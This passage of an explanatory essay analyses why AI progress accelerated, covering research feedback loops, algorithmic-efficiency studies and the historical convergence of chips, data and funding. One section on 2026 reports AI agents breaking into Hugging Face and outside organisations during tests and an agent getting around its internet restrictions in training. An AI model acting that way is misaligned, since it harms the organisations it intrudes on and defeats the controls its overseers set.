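They get this threshold from past growth. Training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so for efficiency to keep doubling at the same pace, research effort has to double each time too. A doubling of efficiency adds about 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5, ECI points. If each point made research 15% more productive, those 4.5 points would nearly double its productivity, which is just about enough. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that each point actually adds around 9%, so a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by only about half, and more people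 and computers have to supply the rest.

A loop of that strength can still speed up progress. In this model, one step of progress leads to about 0.6 of a further step (0.09 × 6.5), which leads to 0.6 of that, and so on, for a total of about two and a half steps. METR's doubling and the judgment of Cunningham and colleagues are therefore compatible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds more generally that progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, and can become self-sustaining before anyone sees it accelerate.

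The 9% is a rough estimate based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are probably too high, but it also seems to be rising. The acceleration might also stay narrow if AI improves at tidy optimisation problems but not at the rest of research. Cunningham and his co-authors give the example of a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so its speed can at most double. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR understood that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

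### Which explanation fits the dates?

The possible causes of the faster pace should have left different traces.

| Explanation | When the change should appear | What it should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | From September 2024 | A jump, then a steeper line for reasoning models only |
| More spending | A year or more after budgets rise | A gradual bend for models of every kind |
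| Help from AI | After coding agents spread in 2025 | A curve that keeps steepening, first at the companies that use AI most |
| Changes in measurement | At different times on different measures | A bend that shrinks when the tasks or scoring change |

Reasoning training may explain the acceleration even though Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1, with a 90% interval that ends in August. On METR's time horizons, it comes in October 2024. Epoch fitted two lines that had to meet, which cannot represent a sudden jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and the small version of o1 scored 136.6 in September, although the old trend would have added only about two points. When scores jump, the second line starts above the first, so the fit has to place the change in slope earlier for the lines to meet. A jump of about three points is enough to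 move the estimated date from September to April.

In Epoch AI's data, models without reasoning training have improved less than half as fast as models with it. This is also consistent with reasoning training causing the acceleration, since more spending should have helped both kinds. The comparison is imperfect because developers moved their best people and most of their new chips to reasoning models.

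Spending explains the 2024 acceleration less well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and steady growth in compute produces a steady rise in the index rather than an acceleration. Reasoning training was also cheap at first. DeepSeek said turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of training V3.

Money may have mattered more to progress since then. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading developers' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. But better models helped bring in that revenue, so it is partly a result of faster progress.

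Changes in measurement have probably exaggerated the speed-up. Epoch AI warns that its index is very uncertain before 2023, so the slow early rate may be wrong, and METR has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models of 2026. But a change of measurement scale cannot explain R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same test in a single training run.

Help from AI came too late to cause the acceleration of 2024, since the tools of that year mostly completed lines of code. It is a stronger candidate for any further acceleration since late 2025, by which time the easy gains from reasoning training should have been running out. A laboratory that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can easily increase that share tenfold, but once the share is large, further growth takes as much compute as scaling up any other training. With reasoning training alone, we should therefore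 expect progress to slow again, whereas growing help from AI should keep speeding it up. Progress in public models had neither slowed nor sped up further by September 2026, perhaps because the two effects roughly cancelled out. The evidence for a second acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic's unreleased models.

### What slowed work in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, models that can act on a computer without a person approving each step, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and the company paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

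On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then paused all other training of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

These pauses mainly affected the newer kind of training, in which a model learns by trial and error. Such a model may run programs and use networks, so it can do damage before anyone releases it, whereas a model learning to predict text only processes a fixed collection. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a two-week pause delays about half a point of progress, far too little to show up in the index. A three-month pause would delay 3.5 points.

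Memory and powered buildings were also in short supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, a leading maker, said in October 2025 that customers had already bought its whole output for 2026. The next month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that chips might sit in storage because the company lacked powered buildings to put them in. Such shortages limit research as well as the largest training runs. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

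METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a lack of compute, data or ideas would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its staff changed their minds about the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in that forecast.

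## How much of the progress does each cause account for?

Several groups of researchers have tried to divide AI progress between more compute and better methods, but their answers for language models differ widely. By one estimate, better methods between 2014 and 2023 improved models as much as using 22,000 times more compute would have. In experiments on small networks, the gain was equivalent to using less than ten times more compute. Much of the gap depends on whether a better method helps large and small models equally.

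Researchers usually measure a method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match an older method's result. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some score and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4.

### Retraining AlexNet

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) calculated how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's score. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the ImageNet pictures. Google's EfficientNet-B0 (2019) matched its score after about four, and each pass needed half as much arithmetic. Together, these savings cut the compute required by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving it about every 16 months. Chips that doubled in efficiency every two years, the usual form of Moore's law, would have improved 11-fold in the same period.

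The figure of 44 depends on some incidental choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Changing how the newer networks' learning rates fell during training often multiplied their measured efficiency by two to four. Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think 44 understates progress, because the calculation begins with AlexNet and leaves out the compute that older methods would have needed to match it.

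The dollar cost of training can fall much faster than the number of operations. Entrants in a contest called DAWNBench cut the cost of training a network that outperformed AlexNet from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold reduction. The savings came from cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and programs that made fuller use of those chips, as well as from better methods.

Karpathy's *Deep Neural Nets* (2022) describes the opposite experiment, which kept the network's size fixed to see how much modern ideas would improve its score. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten postcodes, which had about 1,000 units and learned from 7,291 pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. He then added techniques such as dropout, rectified units and a newer procedure for adjusting the connections. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), these changes more than halved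 the error rate without extra compute or data. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of student exercises based on the experiment, requires only that the finished network take no longer to run, so students could still train it for longer.

Some of the progress since 1989 therefore came from ideas that would have helped LeCun on the computers he had. But Karpathy also tried a small vision transformer with the same compute as LeCun's network, and it did badly, although the design excels on large collections of pictures.

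### Dividing the credit with statistics

Erdil and Besiroglu collected published ImageNet results and fitted a formula that predicts a network's accuracy from its compute, number of training images and year. They use the year as a proxy for better methods, so they attribute any improvement over time that compute and data do not explain to methods.

Compute and methods also reinforce each other, so the contribution of each depends on which is added first. Suppose an old network scores 60%. New methods alone would raise this to 70%, more compute alone to 65%, and both together to 85%. Methods add 10 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, while compute adds 5 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second. Erdil and Besiroglu average each contribution over all orders. This average, known as the Shapley value, is 15 points for methods and 10 for compute in this example.

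By this rule, methods account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to the 2015 network ResNet-50, and compute for the rest. From AlexNet to a very large vision transformer from 2022, methods account for 42%, compute for 44% and extra training images for 15%. Across all the pairs of networks compared, the share for methods ranged from 25% to 71% and was larger in the early years.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown found a slower halving time of 16 months, partly because they measured the compute needed to match AlexNet's score, which is an easy target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves about every three weeks. Older networks could barely have reached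 88% with any amount of compute, so reaching it was due almost entirely to better methods.

### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar approach to 231 language models, scored on Wikipedia articles and a collection of newspaper text. Their starting point was a scaling law for the loss, the measure of error in predicting text:

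loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants to estimate. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of better methods acts like a fixed percentage increase in N and D. In their preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

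At about that rate, nine years of better methods would be equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so multiplied together, the two gains come to 22 billion. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they observed no gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data. Using Shapley values instead, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more text, and 5–40% to methods. They estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2 times, though anything from 3.3 to 46 times would fit their data.

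In this study, "methods" includes better training text as well as more efficient learning, because the formula cannot separate the two when a model learns more from the same number of tokens. OpenAI's use of Reddit votes to pick good web pages would therefore count as an improvement in methods.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a harder problem, which is that companies decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. A company with excellent methods might lead the market with a modest dataset, while a rival with worse methods needs an enormous one to keep up. Large datasets would then appear to help very little, and the formula would overestimate how much methods contributed to the improvement over time. If the companies with the best methods also collect the most text, the formula would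 underestimate how much methods contributed. In one of Whitfill's simulations, methods improved by 45% a year, but the estimate was 93% in the first situation and 16.5% in the second.

Whitfill sees some evidence that Ho and colleagues overstated progress. Experiments that keep the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. They divide by β to get the yearly rate of progress, so a β nine times too small would make that rate nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the gain of 22,000 would shrink to its ninth root, about 3, which is less than half of what Ho and colleagues credit to the transformer alone. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low β to the size of the models in their data. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the figure of 22,000 is sensitive to β than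 that the true gain was 3.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

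| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of calculations instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each connection's adjustments, instead of simpler gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes instead of the transformer's original ones | 1.44 |
| A newer type of unit, SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

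They then tested improvements in combination. If the separate gains multiplied, undoing four improvements at once, which produced something close to an early transformer, should have made training 3.55 times less efficient. It made training only 1.33 times less efficient. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

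Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern network are suited to one another, so a single old part does more harm in it than in the older network it came from. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. Whatever the reason, adding up the gains from papers that each report one improvement will probably overstate AI progress.

Some changes were hard to test on small networks, so the group took estimates from other papers. The estimated gains were perhaps 2 times from mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 times from better data, and 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which is a factor of about 290 below 22,000.

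### An advantage that grows with compute

Most of the shortfall could disappear if the transformer's advantage is larger in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss as the part no model can avoid, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute C:

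LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 / C^0.067

modern transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 / C^0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives an advantage proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

The group's direct comparisons fit this pattern. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The group estimated that the ratio was about 77 at 2017 compute levels. Hernandez and Brown had found a similar gain, 61 times, between a 2014 recurrent translation system and the transformer, though on a different task.

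Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements made to transformers since 2017 as worth about the same at every size, because the early-style transformer's exponent of 0.089 was close to the modern one's 0.093.

Karpathy's failed vision transformer may be an extreme case of the same effect. A design can be worse than its rivals on a small computer and better on a large one, so researchers with little compute may reasonably reject it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that compute is therefore necessary for discovering some methods as well as for using them.

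### From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's

Another gain that depends on scale came in 2022, when DeepMind corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour larger models over more text. DeepMind's recipe, named after its Chinchilla model, increases model size and the amount of text at about the same rate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the difference between the two recommendations to Kaplan and colleagues' use of small models, how they counted parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

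Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so for a given amount of compute, a developer can trade a larger model for more text. Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both recipes. For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of a notable model in 2023, the formulas give:

| Recipe | Parameters | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion |
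| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion |

With the Chinchilla recipe, a developer could match the loss of the 50-billion-parameter model using 3.7 times less compute. At 10^23 FLOP, the reduction is about 7 times. It would have been small at the sizes Kaplan tested, which helps explain why the mistake was hard to notice. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards, but for many models, outsiders don't know which recipe the developers used.

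### How the pieces add up to 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and combined the results. They estimate a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360 times, made up of three factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Tenfold steps (log₁₀) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
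| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |

The changes that depend on scale thus account for 88% of the gain. This share is calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply, so shares of the total itself would not add up to 100%. For example, the total would be 62% lower (a factor of 2.6) without the smaller improvements and more than 99% lower (a factor of 352) without the transformer.

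The result narrows the gap with Ho and colleagues' 22,000 to a factor of about 6.5, but it depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which implies a training run of roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The curves therefore have to hold for runs tens of thousands of times larger than any the group tried.

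Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. The LSTM and transformer exponents differ by only 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues made this difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed to their measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents without fixing that point, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and the Chinchilla recipe still accounted for most of the gain in every case.

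The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at different sizes and much less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. But they trained both networks on passages of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens in long passages, so longer passages might have widened the gap.

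The measured increase from 7.9 to 29 is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The factor of 352 is much less certain, and so is the total.

### One invention or a steady stream?

If a method's value grows with compute, a single invention can look like years of steady progress. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, developers train the same kind of transformer with more and more compute and invent nothing new. Their methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size.

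Cunningham and colleagues make a related point with two formulas. Economists often measure technical progress as whatever growth remains after they have accounted for labour and machinery, and AI researchers have measured methods in the same way. If capability is the quality of methods A times training compute T,

capability = A × T

then better methods always help, even if compute stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

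capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose compute is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing until compute also increases. The claim that Gundlach and colleagues have conclusively shown the simpler formula to be wrong seems fair for the change from LSTMs to transformers at the sizes they tested. But most other improvements in their experiments helped by about the same amount at every size, as the simpler formula assumes.

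Better methods helped developers with large computing budgets most. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues consider might have been equivalent to having only about 20 times as much compute, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give in a decade. By the same accounting, companies with large budgets gained the equivalent of thousands of times as much compute. Google published the transformer for anyone to use, but a university laboratory with a few GPUs gained far less from it than OpenAI did.

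### Estimates from newer models

The experiments only cover methods up to 2023 and leave out reasoning training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training improved models about as much as using 10 times more compute in the earlier stage of training would have, though reasoning models also need much more compute to answer. They also cite Patel and Han, who argued in September 2026 that recent progress in that earlier stage has come mostly from better data.

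Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the value of methods from the combined benchmark scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is how much compute helps and b is the quality of a model's methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. They could then calculate b for other models and see how fast it rose.

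On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Better methods therefore reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. Capability actually rose by 0.55 units a year. It would have risen by about 0.3 with compute held constant, so better methods account for roughly half of the rise.

These figures are very uncertain because each generation of Llama supplied only four models and the generations gave different estimates. Llama 2 implies a 4-fold gain per year, and Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. The full range runs from 1, meaning that methods did not improve, to 50. The central estimate rises to 9-fold per year if we count only the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not they were the most capable.

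In yearly terms, the central estimates compare as follows:

| Study | Measured on | Yearly reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, extrapolated from small models | 2.1 times |
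| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks combined | 6 times |

The last figure should be higher because benchmark scores also reflect improvements made after a model has learned to predict text, including reasoning training. The 2024 study deliberately excluded these improvements. But the 2025 estimate assumes that a method helps equally at every scale, which its authors say they did not have enough data to test.

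Their paper also gives a reason for caution about the 2024 acceleration. When they simulated steady progress, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. This strengthens the case for using several measures of the speed-up.

### What the accounting leaves out

All these studies of language models attribute a large share of the progress to compute, but the growth in compute itself had many causes. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. If chips had merely followed Moore's law, they would have accounted for about an 8-fold increase over those six years. By this crude division, nearly all the rest came from using more chips or running them for longer, which takes money and programs that can divide the work. The studies do not explain why Google had the money or why video games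 had made suitable chips cheap.

The categories also affect one another. Kaplan's scaling law gave OpenAI a reason to pay for a much larger model, but a statistical study counts the resulting gain as compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) suggest that the transformer may have contributed more than its measured 7.2-fold gain, because it let developers use so much compute productively. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result, so developers can afford projects that nobody would otherwise have tried.

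A cause's share of the progress also doesn't measure how easily something else could have replaced it. The transformer accounts for 72% of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, but other groups were working on similar designs and would probably have found one within a few years. A technique with a modest measured gain can also be hard to do without. Hernandez and Brown tried several times to train ShuffleNet, an efficient image-recognition network, without batch normalisation, a method of keeping signals within a steady range. The network learned nothing, though they suspected that choosing the starting values more carefully would have solved the problem.

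## Were the causes really unrelated?

By 2012 fast graphics cards were on sale, the web was full of photographs, a few technology companies had far more money than they needed, and a handful of research groups still trained neural networks. Nobody had arranged this to help AI, so the combination can look like luck. Peddie (2026), in *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, writes that successive generations of engineers each contributed a part of modern AI, many without knowing what their work would lead to.

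People who call these developments unrelated may mean that they had different purposes, that they involved different people, or that they were statistically independent. Two events A and B are independent if

chance of A and B = chance of A × chance of B

so that learning about one tells you nothing about the other. Developments can have different purposes without being independent. A dentist and a baker on the same street work for different reasons and may never have met, but a power cut closes both. A patient who finds the bakery dark at noon would be wise to phone the dentist before walking any further.

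### Smaller transistors

Chips are made of transistors, tiny electronic switches that manufacturers have been shrinking since the 1960s. Shrinking a transistor to 70% of its former length and width reduces its area to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so about twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon.

Nvidia's GeForce 3 of 2001, its first chip with programmable shaders, had 57 million transistors. The GTX 580 of 2010, the card used to train AlexNet, had 3 billion, about 53 times as many. Over those nine years manufacturing moved from a 150-nanometre to a 40-nanometre process, which by itself allows about 14 times as many transistors in the same area (150 / 40, squared). The newer chip was also about four times as large.

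Digital cameras became cheap for the same reason. A camera needs a silicon sensor to capture light, a processor to compress the picture and a memory card to store it. Phones use a type of sensor that NASA engineers developed in the 1990s to make spacecraft cameras smaller, and chipmakers can produce it in much the same way as ordinary chips. The web needed servers and cheap home computers, and later cheap phones.

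If transistors had stopped shrinking in 1995, GPUs, digital photography and the web would all have progressed more slowly, though not equally so, because the magnetic recording used in hard disks and the optical fibre used in long-distance connections improved through separate research. Smaller transistors did not cause anyone to label ImageNet or keep believing in neural networks, but faster chips made it much easier for those who still believed in them to show that they were right.

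### Public money

Many of the strands also drew on American public funding. ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA, opened a computing office in 1962. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how the office's first head, J.C.R. Licklider, and his successors supported language processing, pattern recognition and computer graphics together. One of their projects, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 for work on shared computers, computer-aided design and AI. From 1964 ARPA also supported a massively parallel computer at the University of Illinois, and in 1969 it launched ARPANET, from which the internet developed. The agency later ran the speech recognition contests and helped fund Brook.

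ARPA spread ideas between fields partly by moving people around. According to the National Research Council, it paid for whole teams and brought its researchers together every year. Because it also trained more graduates than its favoured laboratories could employ, many took their tools and methods elsewhere.

Jim Clark's career shows how closely graphics and the web could be connected. He studied at the University of Utah, where an ARPA project had developed methods, now standard in graphics chips, for drawing realistic scenes. At Stanford he designed the Geometry Engine, a chip for the matrix arithmetic of three-dimensional graphics, and he founded Silicon Graphics to sell machines based on it. Mosaic, the first widely used graphical web browser, came from a publicly funded centre at Illinois. In 1994 Clark and one of Mosaic's programmers founded Netscape, which made a later browser.

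The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) traces the Geometry Engine to a university chip-design programme that also produced simpler, faster processors. Those processors inspired the ARM designs in most smartphones. The same report lists other links:

- The National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA and the National Security Agency supported the Stanford library project that developed PageRank, a method of ranking web pages. Members of the project left to found Google in 1998. Google's image search later found pictures for ImageNet, and its advertising profits paid for AI research, so the data and the money partly had the same origin.
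- Researchers in the 1980s designed fast switches to connect the processors of parallel computers. This work led to Infiniband, the network that the Stanford group bought in order to train a large neural network on a few machines.

Communications of the ACM's *Special Issue* (2025) on federal funding adds LLVM, a set of tools for translating programs into instructions for particular chips. Its developers had NSF funding. CUDA and nearly all iPhone software now depend on LLVM, although CUDA existed for several years before Nvidia began using it.

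Dally and Hanrahan trace GPU computing to publicly funded work on parallel computers, stream processing and programming languages for shaders. Both were professors at Stanford when Buck was developing Brook there, and Dally later became Nvidia's chief scientist, so they know this history at first hand but are not neutral judges of its importance. The special issue appeared while the American government was cutting research grants, and its contributors wanted to defend the grants. One contributor, David Patterson, calculates that sales of products based on five of his projects came to about 10,000 times the projects' public funding. But he chose successful projects, and the companies that sold the products also had to invest in them.

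Since 1995, the National Academies have published a chart of such connections, known as the "tire tracks" diagram. The 2020 version has separate lines for university research, industrial research and products, with arrows where ideas or people moved between them. The National Academies acknowledge that a committee selected the arrows as examples and that the chart leaves out research on semiconductors. It therefore omits smaller transistors, the most important cause the strands shared. The chart is good evidence that the connections existed, but it can't show what would have happened without public money.

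Other funders could probably have paid for much of the work, whereas smaller transistors had no comparable substitute. The web, for example, began at CERN, a European physics laboratory. According to the National Academies' own notes to the chart, most GPU hardware development since the early 1980s took place in industry. A $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation paid for most of the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, and companies covered their own employees' expenses.

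Neural network research had the weakest connection to these shared causes. The National Academies present deep learning as a distant result of federal spending on early neural networks, which is fair for the 1950s. But ARPA's AI money later went mainly to laboratories that worked on symbolic reasoning. Marvin Minsky ran one of them, and his 1969 book with Papert turned many people against neural networks. Hinton has said he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because he did not want to depend on American military money. ARPA may therefore have held back neural networks while helping to create the chips and computer networks that later revived them.

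### How lucky was the convergence?

Suppose that the return of neural networks required chips, data, money and people who could train the networks, and that each had a 50% chance of being ready by a given year. These numbers are invented, since history happened only once and nobody can count how often each would be ready. If the four are independent, the chance that all are ready is 0.5^4, or about 6%.

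Now suppose that there is a shared driver, such as rapidly shrinking transistors, with a 50% chance of being present. Each ingredient has a 90% chance of being ready if the driver is present and a 10% chance if it is absent. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four are ready is now

0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 = 0.328

or 33%. The convergence is more than five times as likely as before, although no single ingredient is any likelier. If we learned that three of the ingredients were ready, we would put the chance of the fourth at 90%, because the driver was almost certainly present.

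| Effect of the shared driver | Chance that all four are ready | Chance that none is ready |
|---|---|---|
| None (the ingredients are independent) | 6% | 6% |
| Moderate (70% with it, 30% without it) | 12% | 12% |
| Strong (90% with it, 10% without it) | 33% | 33% |
| Strong for three ingredients, while the fourth is independent | 18% | 18% |

The last row probably fits the history best, with neural network research as the independent cause. Multiplying the four separate chances counts much of the same luck several times.

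The driver was also more dependable than a 50% chance implies. By the 1990s chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for three decades and were planning the next generations years in advance. If we treat the driver as certain and leave neural network research at 50%, the chance of convergence rises to 0.9^3 × 0.5, or 36%. Much of the remaining uncertainty is then about whether enough researchers would keep working on neural networks, and groups in several countries did.

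The ingredients could also arrive at different times, because most remained available once they existed. Backpropagation was known for more than two decades before better chips arrived, and photographs stayed online until somebody collected them. Practical skill is an exception, because it can disappear when the people who have it retire or change fields. If each of the four ingredients' chance of being ready rises from 50% to 80% over eight years, the chance of having all four rises from 6% to 41%, even without a shared driver.

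### After 2012, the strands paid for one another

GPU makers had already adapted their gaming chips for scientists, adding features that *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* describes. They then adapted them for neural networks. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 had 640 units called tensor cores. At every tick of the chip's clock, each could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. At 1.53 billion ticks a second, the tensor cores together could do about 125 trillion operations a second, eight times as many as the chip's ordinary units, though on less precise numbers.

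Later chips were designed less for games. The A100 of 2020 has no monitor port. The H100 of 2022 can calculate with eight-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values. These numbers are much too coarse for most scientific simulations but precise enough for much of neural network training. Nvidia named the feature that manages them the Transformer Engine.

Developers also began to commission data instead of looking for it. Scale AI, founded in 2016, first hired people mainly to label pictures for self-driving cars and later paid them to write and rate answers for language models. Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14.3 billion in 2025. Models can also write training text. In 2023, Microsoft trained a small programming model called phi-1 partly on about a billion tokens of textbook-style lessons written by an OpenAI model. Even web text began to cost money. OpenAI used Reddit's votes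 for free in 2019, but in 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts.

AI customers meanwhile replaced game players as Nvidia's main source of income. The company's accounts show the change, in billions of dollars:

| Year to January | Gaming sales | Data-centre sales | All sales | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 2.4 |
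| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 7.3 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 130.5 | 12.9 |

Peddie dates AI's dominance of GPU work from 2018, but games still brought in more than half of Nvidia's sales that year. Nvidia's annual sales to data centres first exceeded its games sales in the year to January 2023. Two years later, Nvidia spent more on research and development than its entire revenue in the year to January 2019.

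TSMC, Nvidia's main manufacturer, went through a similar change. In 2024, 51% of its revenue came from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, and 35% came from phones. AI had benefited for decades from smaller transistors that other customers paid for, and sales of AI chips were now funding a large part of the next generation.

If neural networks had failed in 2012, game companies would still have bought GPUs and people would still have posted photographs. By 2024, many suppliers of chips, data and money would have been doing something else if not for AI. The later acceleration was therefore less of a coincidence than the return of neural networks had been. Developers who succeeded with one model could afford better chips and data for the next, and eventually their models could help with the research too.

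These connections explain why all the ingredients were available in 2024, but not why progress sped up that year, since many of the ingredients were years older. Progress also depended partly on luck. For example, programmers had already written plenty of software tests that could be used to train reasoning models.

Because the strands depend on the same income, they are also more likely to weaken together, as in the right-hand column of the probability table. If AI companies' revenue fell sharply, they would buy fewer chips and less data, and Nvidia and TSMC would have less to invest in new designs and factories. Gaming sales could not make up the difference. They brought Nvidia $11.4 billion in the year to January 2025, less than the company spent on research and development.

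## How can historians weigh causes that only worked together?

AlexNet needed two gaming cards and 1.2 million labelled photographs. Krizhevsky would have had nothing to train it on without the photographs, and the six days of training would have taken between three weeks and ten months on ordinary processors, depending on which speed comparison is right. Nobody can say how much of the victory came from the cards and how much from the photographs, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area comes from its length. Historians still have to decide which causes to emphasise, and philosophers have proposed several ways to do it.

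### Sets of conditions that were enough

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Nor was it sufficient, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit and those other conditions were enough together, and the other conditions would not have been enough without it. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, the result happens if and only if

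(A and X) or Y

where A is the cause, X is whatever else A needed, and Y covers every other set of conditions that would have been enough.

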